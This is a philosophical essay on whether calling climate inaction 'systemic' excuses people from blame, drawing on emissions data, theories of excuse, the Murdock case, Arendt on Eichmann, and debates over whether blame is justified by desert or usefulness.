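# Systemic causes and moral responsibility for collective failures such as climate inaction

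## The argument that a systemic failure is no one's fault

A collective failure is a harm that many people together cause or fail to prevent. Climate inaction is the largest current example. In the 2015 Paris Agreement, nearly every state agreed to keep global warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels and to aim for 1.5°C. The UN Environment Programme (UNEP) now says that the world will pass 1.5°C whatever anyone does. Its October 2026 summary, which the blog Desdemona Despair reprinted as *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), puts 2025 greenhouse gas emissions at 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent (the amount of CO2 that would cause the same warming), about the same as in 2024. If countries keep their new pledges in full, emissions will fall by 11 to 15 per cent by 2035, but returning to 1.5°C by the end of the century would require a 45 per cent fall. Climate Action Tracker's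 *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) projects 2.7°C of warming by 2100 on current policies, and 2.6°C if governments meet their 2030 and 2035 targets. UNEP's figures are 2.8°C and 2.6°C, according to Al-Monitor's *World falling 'dangerously short' on climate action* (2026). The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil CO2 emissions decrease in 2026* (2026) forecasts a 0.4 per cent drop in CO2 from fossil fuels this year, partly because the Iran conflict has reduced oil use. But deforestation and other changes in land use bring total CO2 emissions to 43.3 billion tonnes, up from 42.8 billion in 2025.

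None of this would be a failure if nobody could have done anything about it. UNEP finds that climate policies do reduce emissions, and that 63 countries cut theirs over the past decade by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion. Delay has also made the job harder. If the world had started in 2019, cutting emissions by 5.0 per cent a year would have kept warming within a tenth of a degree of the 1.5°C limit. The world now needs to cut them by 5.7 per cent a year, and warming will still peak at 1.7 or 1.8°C. "We've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions," said Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote the UNEP report, as quoted in Simmone Shah's *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (2026). Her remark raises the question of who "we" are and whether we are to blame. A common reply is that the failure is systemic, so blame is out of place.

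### The systemic defence

That reply is an argument, though people seldom spell it out. Written in steps, the systemic defence runs:

1. Institutions, incentives and habits produced the failure to stop climate change. The failure is systemic.
2. When a failure is systemic, no one is morally at fault for it.
3. So no one is morally at fault for the failure to stop climate change.
4. People deserve blame only for what is their fault.
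5. So no one deserves blame for the failure to stop climate change.

Hardly anyone disputes the first sentence of step 1. Power companies built grids around coal and gas, and planners laid out suburbs assuming every household would own a car. Shareholders want their return this year, and ministers face an election long before rising seas flood anyone's home. Philosophers call such a lasting pattern of roles, rules, incentives and habits a social structure, and people do most of what they do about energy within one.

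The argument depends mainly on step 2. Step 3 follows from steps 1 and 2 only if "systemic" means the same thing in both, and the word has at least four senses in this debate. Each sense requires a different extra premise to get from "systemic" to "no one's fault", so there are at least four separate arguments.

### Four senses of "systemic"

Sometimes "systemic" means only that the failure has social causes. An economist or a sociologist can explain why emissions stay high by pointing to prices, laws and customs, without blaming anyone. To get from this to step 2, the defender must add the premise that people are not at fault for what social conditions caused them to do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Responsibility* sets out an old worry behind this premise, that our choices depend on our characters, and our characters on an upbringing that none of us chose. The premise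 is also general enough to cover murder, which has social causes too, and this is why the comparison with murder keeps coming up.

Others who call the failure systemic mean that the people in it acted under pressure or in ignorance. A tenant cannot replace the landlord's gas boiler. A nurse on night shifts in a town without buses has to drive, and a motorist in 1960 had most likely never heard of the greenhouse effect. This argument adds the premise that people deserve no blame for a wrong they did under enough pressure, or through ignorance they could not reasonably have corrected. Aristotle already counted coercion and force of circumstances as excuses. Unlike the appeal to social causes, this argument applies to each person separately, so it shows that no one is at fault only if sufficient pressure or ignorance of this kind excuses everyone who took part.

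In a third sense of the word, a failure is systemic because each person's contribution was too small to matter. UNEP estimates that five more years of emissions at the present rate will add about 200 billion tonnes of CO2 to the atmosphere and about 0.1°C to peak warming. At that rate, one tonne of CO2 adds about half a trillionth of a degree, and someone who emits ten tonnes a year for sixty years warms the planet by roughly 0.3 billionths of a degree. No instrument could detect the difference, and no flood or heatwave seems to depend on it. The defence rests on the premise that people are at fault for a harm only if it would have been smaller had they acted otherwise, a condition philosophers call difference-making.

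Finally, "systemic" may mean that no agent controlled the outcome. Even China, which produces 32 per cent of the world's fossil CO2 according to the Global Carbon Project, could not have stopped global warming alone. On this reading, the missing premise is that an outcome can be someone's fault only if some agent controlled it. This premise too is supported by a traditional idea, that we are not responsible for what we cannot control.

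Lacking control over the outcome is easy to confuse with having little effect on it, because both are true of the ordinary motorist. A large state also lacks control, but it can have a much larger effect than a motorist. Climate Action Tracker estimates that removing the United States' emissions targets adds 0.06 or 0.07°C to projected warming at the end of the century.

### Individuals, organisations and society

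"No one" is as ambiguous as "systemic". Someone who blames people for climate inaction may mean individuals, such as frequent flyers, voters, ministers or chief executives. They may also mean organisations, such as oil companies, political parties and states, or society or mankind as a whole, as when people say that "we" have failed. UNEP describes the cause as "decades of insufficient climate action" without saying who failed to act. Climate Action Tracker, by contrast, has a chapter on "the extent of government failure" and singles out the United States, Canada and New Zealand for rolling back their climate policies.

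A defence that clears one of these targets may not clear another. The arithmetic of half-trillionths helps to excuse the motorist, but not the G20, the group of large economies whose members (excluding the African Union) account for 76 per cent of world emissions. Ignorance might excuse a household in 1985, but not an energy ministry with its own scientists. Mankind has no procedure for making decisions, so a defender may say that blaming it makes no more sense than blaming the weather. Even if that is right, it does not show that a minister who blocked a particular bill is blameless.

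In 1968 the philosopher David Cooper made a related point about clubs and nations, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Collective Responsibility* (2005). A club can outlive all its present members, so we cannot deduce statements about particular members from a statement about the club. Blame for the club therefore does not automatically pass to its members, and by the same reasoning, clearing the club does not clear them. Whether an organised group can properly be blamed at all is a separate dispute. Steps 2 to 5 of the defence follow only if "no one" covers the same targets of blame in every step.

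### Cause, blame and repair

"Responsible" has several senses as well, which an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates. John slips in Jane's shop and breaks a vase. He is *causally responsible* because he contributed to the outcome, in the same way that a faulty gasket is responsible for a car breaking down. He is probably not *blameworthy*, since he could hardly have avoided the slip except by staying out of the shop. Yet many people think he owes Jane something for the vase. Otherwise she bears the whole loss, though she played no part in the accident. This kind of duty to help put a harm right, regardless of who was at fault, is called *forward-looking responsibility*.

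Causing harm, deserving blame and having a forward-looking responsibility can each occur without the others. If John had been juggling the vase when he broke it, he would deserve blame as well as having caused the breakage. If he had juggled it and caught it, he would deserve some blame though he broke nothing. The shop assistant who has to sweep up the pieces has a forward-looking responsibility but neither caused the breakage nor deserves blame for it.

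The same holds for groups. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes forward-looking responsibility as what an agent can be expected to do to remedy a harm and prevent it from recurring, regardless of blame. Iris Marion Young based a theory of injustice on this kind of responsibility. The conclusion of the systemic defence is only about blame, so a person could accept all five steps and still hold that rich countries must cut their emissions fastest, or that oil companies should pay for sea walls.

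### Excuse, justification and mitigation

A person can escape blame in more than one way. Suppose John knocks over a vase in a shop while lunging to catch a falling child. He has a *justification*, because he did the right thing in the circumstances. Suppose instead that he picks up the vase and drops it, having been unable to read a notice in a foreign language asking customers not to touch. Handling the vase was still wrong, but he has an *excuse*, a fact that removes or reduces blame for a wrong act. If he had read the notice but wasn't thinking because he had been up all night with a sick baby, most of us would still blame him, but less. This is *mitigation*, a partial excuse.

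*The Power of Excuses*, by the philosopher Paulina Sliwa, uses two cases to distinguish justification from excuse under pressure. In the first, a villain threatens to kill a parent's child unless the parent compliments his hideous sweater. The parent lies, and the lie is justified. In the second, a witness gives false testimony after a frightening police interrogation, and an innocent person goes to prison. The witness acted wrongly because the threats against her, though serious, were not as serious as years in prison, but she may still have an excuse.

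R. Jay Wallace draws the line differently, holding that an excuse shows the person did not really violate a moral obligation. Sliwa objects that this makes excuses into justifications and leaves no room for people like the witness. The disagreement matters for the climate because it affects what people with good excuses may owe. On Wallace's view, a driver with a good excuse has broken no obligation, whereas on Sliwa's the driver has done wrong and may still owe an explanation, an apology or some form of compensation. In her example, a housemate's favourite mug slips from your soapy hands. You have an excuse, but you would still be behaving badly if you shrugged and said nothing.

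The systemic defence could therefore come in three strengths. In the strongest version, people who fly, drive and vote for cheap fuel do nothing wrong. In the second, they do wrong but have a complete excuse. In the weakest, they only deserve less blame than they would in a better-arranged society. The weakest version is the easiest to believe, but it doesn't support step 5, that no one deserves blame at all.

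### Who uses the defence

People with very different aims use the systemic defence, but they seldom use all of it. Ordinary consumers usually apply the argument about size to themselves, saying that one flight more or less changes nothing. Politicians in countries with around one per cent of world emissions, including Britain and Australia, have often said the same about their countries. Company executives prefer to cite pressure, saying that they sell what customers want to buy and that a competitor would sell it if they stopped.

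Campaigners who use the protest slogan "system change, not climate change" make a more selective version of the argument, excusing the commuter but still blaming the oil company. They worry that blaming consumers shields companies and governments, because people preoccupied with guilt about their holidays pay less attention to pipelines, subsidies and building codes. Some companies have given grounds for this suspicion. In the mid-2000s the oil company BP ran an advertising campaign that popularised the phrase "carbon footprint" and invited people to calculate their own.

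The argument also appeals to people because it seems fair. Blaming "all of us" includes people who have emitted almost nothing, and António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said at the launch of the UNEP report that "those least responsible are suffering first and worst", Al-Monitor reported. The philosopher Steven Sverdlik argued in 1987 that it is unfair to blame people for a result they did not intend, whether they produced it alone or with others. On that principle, very few people could be blamed for climate change, since people who drive to work, for example, do not intend to melt ice sheets.

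Some philosophers have the opposite fear from the campaigners, that blaming groups may let individuals escape blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this among the objections to collective responsibility. Blaming a system could also let individuals escape blame, including the executives and ministers whom the campaigners most want to hold to account.

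## Whether the social causes of murder excuse murderers

The simplest form of the systemic defence rests on the premise that social causes excuse people. Murder is a good test of this premise because statisticians have studied its social causes for nearly two centuries, and almost everyone still thinks murderers deserve blame.

The Belgian astronomer Adolphe Quetelet began that work with French criminal court records for 1826 to 1831. In a passage from his 1835 book, reprinted in MacTutor's *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* (2006), he noted that the same crimes recurred every year in nearly the same numbers and drew the same punishments in the same proportions. The totals varied by as much as a tenth, but he thought them steady enough to predict how many people would become murderers, forgers or poisoners, almost as one can forecast births and deaths. He concluded that society prepares the ground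 for crimes and that the criminal is the instrument. He found this comforting because, if the same causes produce the same effects, a country that changes its institutions, habits and education can expect less crime.

That last point is about prevention, and it could be true whether or not criminals deserve blame. Only the word "instrument" suggests that they don't, since nobody blames a knife for a stabbing. The court records don't support that suggestion, because they count the people who killed without showing whether any of them could have held back.

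*Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* (Jahoda, 2015) recounts that Quetelet claimed laws only for large-scale social phenomena, whereas the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle held in 1857 that laws determine every individual act. Buckle wrote that in a given state of society a certain number of people must kill themselves, and that neither love of life nor fear of the next world can prevent it. The logician John Venn called this fatalism, meaning the belief that social events can happen independently of people's motives. Venn was right to object, because a yearly total is only the sum of what individuals do. If ten murderers had decided not to kill, ten other people would not have had to kill in their place. Insurers can predict roughly how many crashes drunk drivers will cause next year, but that does not excuse driving drunk.

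### What a murder rate explains

South African police recorded about 26,000 murders in 2024, or about 42 for every 100,000 people. That is roughly 180 times Japan's rate, which is about 0.23 per 100,000 in recent United Nations figures. At Japan's rate, South Africa would have had about 145 murders that year. The usual explanations for the difference are inequality, unemployment, guns, gangs, weak policing and the legacy of apartheid, not an inborn tendency to murder.

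Richard Delgado's *Rotten Social Background* (1985) describes one way a society could produce such a gap. On a theory he takes from the sociologists Robert Merton, Richard Cloward and Lloyd Ohlin, an affluent society teaches everyone to expect success, but its economy allows only some to achieve it, and the frustration of the rest leads to violence. This theory explains the rate of violence, but not why a particular man in Cape Town shot his neighbour over a debt when other men on the street, just as poor and just as able to get a gun, settled theirs some other way.

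There are many such men. Suppose each South African murder had one killer, who was always one of the country's roughly 13 million men aged 15 to 39. Then 499 in 500 of those men killed no one during the year, and about 19 in 20 would kill no one over all twenty-five years of that age range.

This argument is often pushed too far. Nineteen of the twenty did not kill, so the conditions they share do not force people in general to kill. But the twentieth may have had a head injury or a violent father, unlike the others, so their restraint does not show that he could have restrained himself. It does show that we need evidence about a particular murderer, beyond the social causes of the murder rate, to conclude that he could not help it.

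The philosopher Thomas Nagel suggested in his essay *Moral Luck* (1979) that an officer in a concentration camp might have led a quiet and harmless life if the Nazis had never come to power, and that a German who moved to Argentina on business in 1930 might have become such an officer if he had stayed. Nagel called this luck in one's circumstances. If conditions account for the whole gap between South Africa and Japan, more than 99 in 100 South African murderers would not have murdered anyone under Japanese conditions, and Japan must contain thousands of peaceable people who would have killed under South African conditions. It seems unfair to condemn the first group for doing what the second group would have done in the same conditions.

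Nagel thought that we judge people for what they actually do, but also believe that nobody is to blame for what is beyond their control. He could not resolve the conflict between these beliefs, and he did not conclude that the officer is innocent. The comparison alone does not favour leniency either. Michael Zimmerman has argued that people who would freely have done the same wrong, but have done nothing to be blamed for, are as blameworthy as those who did it. On that view, we should think worse of some people in Osaka rather than better of the man in Cape Town.

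Zimmerman's conclusion is hard to believe, but the example shows that "others would have done it too" is no excuse by itself. It is a better reason for modesty when judging others. In a 1964 lecture, *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, the political theorist Hannah Arendt argued that people can judge a wrong without thinking themselves incapable of it. A judge who condemns a murderer can still think that, in other circumstances, he might have committed murder himself.

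### The causal theory of excuse

The premise about social causes is a specific version of what legal theorists call the causal theory of excuse. The textbook chapter *Underlying Theories of "Excuse"* states this theory as the view that we should not blame a person for conduct caused by factors outside her control. The theory explains why we ordinarily excuse someone whose mental illness led her to commit a crime, since she is not to blame for being ill, but do not excuse someone who got himself drunk first.

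It also seems to help the poor. The criminologist Norval Morris, whom Delgado quotes, observed that a bad social background is statistically a stronger cause of crime than psychosis. If psychosis excuses people because it causes crime, a bad background should excuse them even more.

In *Causation and the Excuses* (1985), the philosopher of law Michael Moore attacked the theory that people are excused for acts that have causes outside their control. His main objection is that every human act has such causes, including genes, upbringing and recent events. The theory would therefore excuse everyone for everything, but some people plainly have no excuse for what they do.

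Stephen Morse, in *Causation, Compulsion, and Involuntariness* (1994), also argues that an act is not excused merely because it was caused. A writer turns on her desk lamp because the room has grown dark. The darkness caused her to do it, but she could have sat in the dark, and there is no reason to think her less responsible for turning on the lamp. Morse then compares a terrorist who plants a bomb for a political cause with a deluded woman who plants one because she believes it will magically bring peace on earth. Both acts have causes. If we excuse only the deluded woman, it is because she could not reason properly about what she was doing. Similarly, we excuse children because they are less able to reason, not because we think their behaviour has more causes than an adult's.

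Morse can therefore answer Morris's comparison. Psychosis excuses a person when it leaves him unable to understand what he is doing, regardless of how often it leads to crime. Poverty would likewise excuse someone if it left him unable to reason or faced him with a choice so dreadful that nobody could expect him to choose well. It sometimes does, and social conditions can cause ignorance and duress, which are excuses. But we cannot infer any of these facts about a person from the existence of a social cause alone.

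The bolder of two ways to resist the objection is to accept its conclusion. Some philosophers, including Derk Pereboom, think that no one ever deserves blame in the sense that matters here, and the fact that we blame people all the time does not refute them. Moore makes this complaint about his ally Morse, who defends our practices of blame by showing that they do not treat causes as excuses. A sceptic wants to know whether those practices are justified at all. Moore thinks that only a worked-out moral theory can answer that, by showing how people can be responsible for acts that have causes beyond their control.

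Even if free will sceptics are right that all causes excuse wrongdoing, this does little to support the systemic defence, because social causes would excuse no more than any others. The oil executive would have an excuse, but so would the contract killer and the campaigner who unfairly blames a commuter for driving to work. People who call climate inaction systemic usually mean to contrast it with ordinary wrongdoing, which would be equally excused.

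### Attempts to revive the theory

The other way to resist is to say that only some acts have causes that excuse. Morse calls this "selective determinism" and finds it wildly implausible, since there is no reason why the laws of nature should apply to burglars from poor homes and not to embezzlers from rich ones. Anders Kaye (2005), in *Resurrecting the Causal Theory of the Excuses*, tries to defend it. Kaye says causal explanations of human conduct frighten us because they threaten our sense that we are in control and have a self at all. So we accept them warily, case by case, without drawing a general conclusion. He calls this attitude "provisional determinism" and argues that the criminal law could reasonably adopt it.

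Kaye may well be right about how juries think. But if nobody deserves blame for acts whose causes lay beyond their control, a killer whose life story the jury found too unsettling to accept has as good an excuse as one whose story they believed. Kaye complains that rival theories make blame a matter of luck, and his own theory seems open to the same complaint.

The best part of Kaye's *Excuses in Exile* (2015) compares two facts we might learn about a killer. The first is that he had a mental disease at the time and so could not properly appreciate that killing was wrong. The second is that his father abused him physically and sexually throughout his childhood, which left him much more prone to violence. Kaye says that either fact is likely to move us to some sympathy, and he is probably right. Yet only the first is a standard ground for an insanity defence. Moore and Morse can explain the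 difference, because the abused man knew that killing was wrong and could act on that knowledge, though perhaps with more difficulty than most of us. That difficulty is a good reason to blame him less.

According to *Against Retribution*, an essay by one of his critics, Moore denies that learning about the many causes of a crime should soften our attitude to the criminal. His objection to the causal theory does not require him to be so severe, because it shows only that a cause is not automatically an excuse. A person's particular history might still have made it harder for them to do right.

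The newest revival, Louise Kennefick's *Bounded Causal Theory* (2025), uses causal theory to support only a partial defence, which would be open to any kind of defendant. Kennefick tries to answer three objections: that everyone would then have a complete excuse, that most people in the same circumstances commit no crime, and that it is difficult to prove the circumstances led to the act. A partial defence would mean that a deprived killer deserves less blame, but the systemic defence works only if he deserves none.

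### Rotten social background

An American court came close to considering whether social causes could completely excuse a murderer. In June 1968, five Marine lieutenants and a woman, all white, walked into a hamburger shop in Washington. Benjamin Murdock and Gordon Alexander, who were black, were at the other end of the counter. One of the group called them a racist name, and both men drew guns. Two Marines were killed, and another Marine and the woman were seriously wounded. Murdock was sentenced to twenty years to life for two murders and several assaults. The D.C. Circuit decided his appeal, *United States v. Alexander*, in 1972, but the case is usually dated 1973 because the court amended its opinion that January.

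Delgado reports that Murdock grew up poor in the Watts district of Los Angeles after his father left the family, and that he learned from racist treatment to fear and hate white people. A psychiatrist testified that this "rotten social background" had impaired his control over his behaviour, but would not call him insane. The trial judge told the jury to ignore the background and consider only whether Murdock's mental condition met the legal test of insanity. The jury found him sane, and the appeal court upheld the conviction by two votes to one.

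David Bazelon, the court's chief judge, dissented. He thought the jury should have been free to acquit Murdock if it found his self-control badly enough impaired, whether or not he had a recognised illness. Bazelon also hoped such trials would teach the public how some of their fellow citizens lived. He was much less sure what to do with Murdock after an acquittal. Releasing him, locking him up as a precaution and reprogramming him psychologically all seemed unacceptable. Bazelon's long-term remedy for violent crime was to redistribute income.

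In a lecture published in 1976, Bazelon set two conditions for just punishment. The defendant's mental and emotional controls must have been intact, and society must have treated him well enough to be entitled to condemn him. If Murdock could not control himself, he had an excuse, and no one should have blamed him. If he could, but his country had treated him disgracefully, then the country was in a poor position to condemn him, as a father who beats his son is in a poor position to punish the boy for hitting a classmate. But the classmate can still complain, and so could the dead Marines' families, who had not impoverished Watts. Bazelon's second condition gives them no reason to think Murdock blameless.

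Morse replied to Bazelon that every environment makes some choices easy and others hard, but that hardship rarely removes the power to choose. He added that to treat a poor man as unable to obey the law is to treat him as less than a person. Morse also denied that poverty causes crime, arguing that some poor people obey the law and some rich people break it. That is a bad argument, since smoking causes cancer even though some smokers never get it. Morse did not need the argument, because if causes do not excuse, he could have granted that poverty causes a great deal of crime.

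Delgado wanted the courts to take the defence more seriously than Morse did. He had earlier proposed an excuse for people whom captors had brainwashed into crime, and the law professor Joshua Dressler objected that the same reasoning would cover someone from a deprived neighbourhood. Delgado agreed that it might, and took this as a reason to consider both defences. He reported in 1985 that no jurisdiction accepted deprivation alone as a defence.

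### Arendt on cogs

Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to the Nazi death camps, worked within a system much more tightly organised than a poor neighbourhood. At his trial in Jerusalem in 1961, the defence presented him as a small cog in a large machine. Arendt called this the cog theory and accepted part of it. She thought that a political scientist describing a bureaucracy has to treat its officials as replaceable, and that only Hitler was irreplaceable in the Third Reich. She agreed that if Eichmann had refused, somebody else could and would have done the work.

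She denied that any of this answers what a court asks a defendant, which is whether he committed the crime and why. If he replies that the system did it and he was only a cog, the court will ask why he became a cog, or stayed one. Elsewhere she compared this plea to that of a criminal who cites crime statistics and says he only did what was expected, since somebody had to do it. Martin Wagner (2016), in *The Ethics of Eichmann's Defense*, points out that what this criminal says may be true. Quetelet could have predicted a murder in that district that year. But the prediction would not have identified the murderer, and the man talks as if he had only watched the crime he committed.

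Arendt said judges should treat the system as they treat poverty when a poor man commits a crime, as a mitigating circumstance and not as an excuse. By "excuse" she meant a complete one, but she did allow some. Valentin Beck (2020), in *Two forms of responsibility*, quotes her as accepting "complete powerlessness" as a valid excuse for not taking political responsibility. On Beck's reading, she did not expect ordinary Germans to fight the regime, but she thought they could have withdrawn from public life and so kept out of its crimes. A man who organised the deportations cannot claim to have been powerless in that sense, because he could have asked for another job.

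### Blame is not a fixed sum

Condemning a murderer from a terrible neighbourhood need not let the government off. People who accept the argument so far may still worry that it does, because they assume there is a fixed amount of blame, so that more for the killer leaves less for everyone else. Zimmerman criticised this assumption in *Sharing Responsibility* (1985). If a woman pays a man to kill her husband, he is fully to blame for the killing, but it would be absurd for her to claim that this reduces her own blame. He is also no less guilty because someone hired him.

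Blame has no fixed total to be shared out. How much a person deserves depends on what he did, what he knew and how far he could control himself. The pie picture may be tempting because damages do have to add up to the loss. If the two of them owe the husband's children a million pounds, then the more she pays, the less he has to.

If a government leaves lead in the water pipes and the lead damages a boy's brain, he may grow up with less self-control and deserve less blame for a later assault. That reduction depends on the damage to his brain, not on how much blame the government deserves, so it would be the same if the lead had come from a natural spring.

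When Arendt said "where all are guilty, no one is", she was complaining about post-war Germans who had done nothing but loudly declared their guilt, which made it harder to pick out the people who had committed the crimes. Her remark can sound like the pie picture, but the danger she described comes from spreading blame to people who do not deserve it, and that is no reason to withhold blame from a government that does.

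The government will usually deserve blame for something different. The man in Cape Town is to blame for one death. A minister who knows that better detective work and fewer illegal guns would save thousands of lives a year, and has the money for both but spends it on something trivial, is to blame for letting many people die. This is true even though nobody will be able to say which victims would have lived.

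## Moral condemnation and practical effect as separate questions

Someone may object that blaming such a minister will not bring the murder rate down. That may be true, but whether blame would help is a different question from whether she deserves it. The main reply to the systemic defence is that it runs together four questions we can ask about any collective failure:

1. What explains it?
2. Who, if anyone, is blameworthy for it?
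3. What would put it right?
4. Would blaming anyone help?

Neither the systemic causes of the failure to stop climate change nor the fastest way to cut emissions settles whether anyone acted badly. Yet people who defend those involved argue that no one is blameworthy because the system caused the failure. Many add that reproach is out of place because new laws and cheaper batteries would cut emissions faster.

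The most effective way to reduce a harm may have little to do with condemning the people who cause it, and murder is an example. In 2002 the sociologist Anthony Harris and colleagues estimated that, without the improvements in medical care since 1960, the United States would have had 45,000 to 70,000 murders a year in the late 1990s instead of 15,000 to 20,000. If they were roughly right, ambulances and surgeons did more to hold down the murder rate than condemnation could have, without changing why Americans shoot and stab each other. Yet knowing this doesn't lead anyone to blame a man less for stabbing his neighbour.

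A person can also deserve blame when voicing it would be foolish. Cabantangan (2024), in *Playing the Game of Praise and Blame*, gives the example of a man holding hostages, who is plainly blameworthy, though it may be a bad idea to tell him so before he lets them go. Similarly, a minister who sold a coal company her vote on a carbon tax that would have been very effective would deserve blame even if exposing her changed nothing.

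Some people object that prosecuting oil companies addresses past conduct without solving the climate problem. In *Justice and Climate Change*, the philosopher of science Evan Arnet (2023) answers that this is also true of murder, since punishing the murderer does not bring back the dead. The comparison shows that blame can be appropriate even when it does not undo the harm. Whether prosecuting oil companies would deter anyone is a separate question, and deterrence is harder to establish.

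Campaigners can also confuse the two questions. Proving that an oil company lied does not show that suing it will reduce emissions. Even if every executive who misled the public resigned tomorrow, power stations would burn just as much coal the next day.

### How an explanation can bear on blame

The four questions are not completely independent. Whether people are blameworthy depends partly on what they could control and what they could have known, and social scientists can investigate both.

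Those who study atrocities have argued for decades about whether explaining an atrocity excuses it. Primo Levi, who survived Auschwitz, held that one must not understand what happened there, because "to understand is almost to justify", but the historian Christopher Browning wrote that "explaining is not excusing". Pleasants (2021), in *Excuse and justification*, quotes both and thinks both are too simple, because an explanation is not itself an excuse but can supply evidence for one.

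His main example is the German Order Police, who massacred hundreds of thousands of Jewish civilians in Poland in 1942 and 1943. Browning argued that most of the men killed reluctantly and knew it was wrong. They could have refused without official punishment, but the social pressure to go along was strong. Daniel Goldhagen studied the same police and argued that they killed willingly because they believed it was right. The men's only possible excuse would be social pressure if Browning is correct, or not knowing better if Goldhagen is. Neither historian thought his own explanation excused the men, but we have to know which explanation is true before we can consider the right excuse.

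Pleasants thinks a reasonable person might disagree with Browning and partly excuse the men, since Browning admitted that in their place he could have been "either a killer or an evader". The admission is good evidence that the pressure was strong. But the worse the act, the more pressure it takes to excuse it, and embarrassment in front of one's comrades does very little to excuse shooting a child.

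Some explanations leave blame as it was or increase it. In the simplest case Jones discusses in *Explanation and Condemnation*, we explain a harmful act by saying that the person wanted to do harm and knew what he was doing. We then understand the act but have no reason to condemn it less. Jones expects deeper explanations to soften us, for example by showing that the wrongdoer did not really grasp what he was doing or that misfortune had damaged him. These explanations soften blame by pointing to ignorance or impairment, but other deep explanations increase it. Arnet recounts that ExxonMobil's scientists were predicting global warming with impressive accuracy as early as the 1970s, and that the company later spread doubt about it. This helps explain why governments acted so late, and it is also a strong reason to blame the company.

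Blame also depends on whether a remedy was available, because nobody is to blame for an outcome that nobody could have prevented. Two towns might both have high emissions because everyone drives. The first cannot afford buses, while residents of the second have voted three times against a small tax that would have paid for them. A sociologist might correctly call both towns "car-dependent", but the voters in the second have much less of an excuse.

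### Desert and usefulness

Some philosophers go further and think that the good effects of blame are what justify it. If they are right, we cannot decide who is blameworthy without asking whether blaming them would help.

J. J. C. Smart defended a bold version of this view in 1961. Jefferson (2018), in *Instrumentalism about Moral Responsibility Revisited*, quotes his example of two schoolboys. Threats and promises make no difference to a boy who is too stupid to do his homework, but they can get a lazy boy to do it. For Smart, this is why it makes sense to hold only the lazy boy responsible. Smart thinks this is true even if the lazy boy's environment entirely determines what he does, because "one part of the environment is the threatening schoolmaster".

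Smart's view gives the systemic defence only limited support. The lazy boy cannot excuse himself by saying that his surroundings made him lazy. And if blame is one of the incentives people respond to, blaming people is one way to change the system. The view does support a narrower defence, that people are not blameworthy if blaming them would do no good. A motorist who would not respond to any reproach would then escape blame, but a chief executive who worries about her reputation would not.

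If blame is justified only when it is useful, the most stubborn people have the best excuse, which is hard to accept. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Praise and Blame* raises this objection with the case of someone who reacts badly to criticism. Flattery would do more to improve his behavior, but he may still deserve the criticism. If usefulness were all that mattered, he could deserve it only in the way a cracked mug does, where pointing out the crack is useful but nobody thinks the mug is blameworthy.

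Blaming the wrong person can also be useful. In 1757 the British navy shot Admiral John Byng for failing to do his utmost in a battle off Minorca. Voltaire joked in *Candide* that the English think it good to kill an admiral now and then to encourage the others. The execution may have encouraged other admirals, but that wouldn't be evidence that Byng deserved it.

In his 1962 lecture *Freedom and Resentment*, Strawson tried to describe what theories like Smart's leave out. If someone treads on your hand by accident while trying to help you, it may hurt as much as if he had done it out of contempt, but you will not resent it in the same way. Strawson used the term "reactive attitudes" for resentment, gratitude, indignation and other responses to the good will, ill will or indifference people show in their actions. On this view, "he was pushed" and "he didn't know" are answers to blame because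 they show that the injury did not express the ill will or disregard that we resent, whereas "blaming him won't do any good" does not show this. Strawson agreed with critics of the usefulness theory that the power of blame to regulate behaviour is "not even the right sort of basis" for blaming people.

He contrasted the reactive attitudes with what he called the objective attitude, in which we see a person as someone to manage, treat or train. We often take this attitude towards very young children and people with severe mental illness, and we can take it towards anyone for a while, for instance when making policy. An economist designing a fuel tax has to think of motorists as people who will drive less if petrol costs more. Systemic explanations may sound like excuses because they come from people who have good professional reasons to set blame aside, and we easily forget that doing so doesn't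 show that nobody deserves it.

### Justifying a practice and justifying an act

Newer theories that appeal to effects avoid many of these objections by distinguishing the practice of blame from particular acts of blaming. Manuel Vargas's theory, as Cabantangan sets it out, has two tiers. Suppose a friend steals money from your wallet. At the first tier, you can justify blaming her by pointing out that she took it on purpose, which shows ill will towards you. At the second, Vargas justifies having rules that look back at what people did and why, on the grounds that living by such rules makes people more responsive to moral considerations over time. So you don't need to work out whether blaming your friend will reform her.

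McGeer (2014), in *P. F. Strawson's Consequentialism*, reads Strawson in a similar way, though she admits that few others do. Her evidence includes his remark that if some of our practices turn out not to have the good effects we supposed, we may have good reason to drop or change them. She compares blame to friendship. Friendship makes the world better, but a man who helped his friends only after calculating the general good would not be much of a friend. He should help a friend move out of an apartment without calculating, and stop to think only when something alerts him that the case is unusual, such as a request to help move a body.

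On a two-tier theory, a defender of oil executives cannot argue that they are blameless because blaming them won't cut emissions. Whether blame fits them depends on what they did and knew. The defender would have to attack the rule that lets us blame people for harm they knowingly and avoidably caused, and without that rule we could not blame murderers either. A two-tier theorist might still want a narrower change, exempting tiny contributions to large harms from blame, if blaming people for them did more damage than good. Evidence about effects would then help decide who is blameworthy.

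Vargas's critics think this kind of reform could go much further than he wants. Kelly McCormick objects that a different set of rules might improve people just as well as the backward-looking ones, and Derk Pereboom argues that a more openly forward-looking practice would do it better. If Pereboom is right, the effects Vargas cites in support of our practice would be a reason to replace it. Jefferson stays closer to Smart. She thinks that people whose moral capacities our practice could not develop or maintain are not responsible agents, but she does not require every act of blaming to do good. She also agrees that we have to look back at what someone did, and why, to decide whether they did wrong. In her view, effects matter when we decide how to respond.

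In *The self-effacing functionality of blame*, Queloz (2020) argues that blame would not be useful if everyone thought of it only as a tool. An activist who doesn't care about the climate might tell a frequent flyer that he is to blame, only because she has read that reproach makes people fly less. He will feel remorse only if he thinks she is right to blame him, and he cannot think so merely because her reproach works. It works only once he sees something wrong with his flights, and he then has a moral reason to accept the blame. Queloz concludes that the usefulness of blame helps to explain why we have the practice, while moral reasons justify it.

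This seems a better division than McGeer's, since it lets us say that blame is useful without making Byng's guilt depend on the morale of other admirals. But the argument applies only to blame that changes someone's mind. An airline that cuts its emissions because it fears a boycott doesn't have to think it deserves one, and the effect on the climate is the same.

### Whether explaining a wrong leads people to condone it

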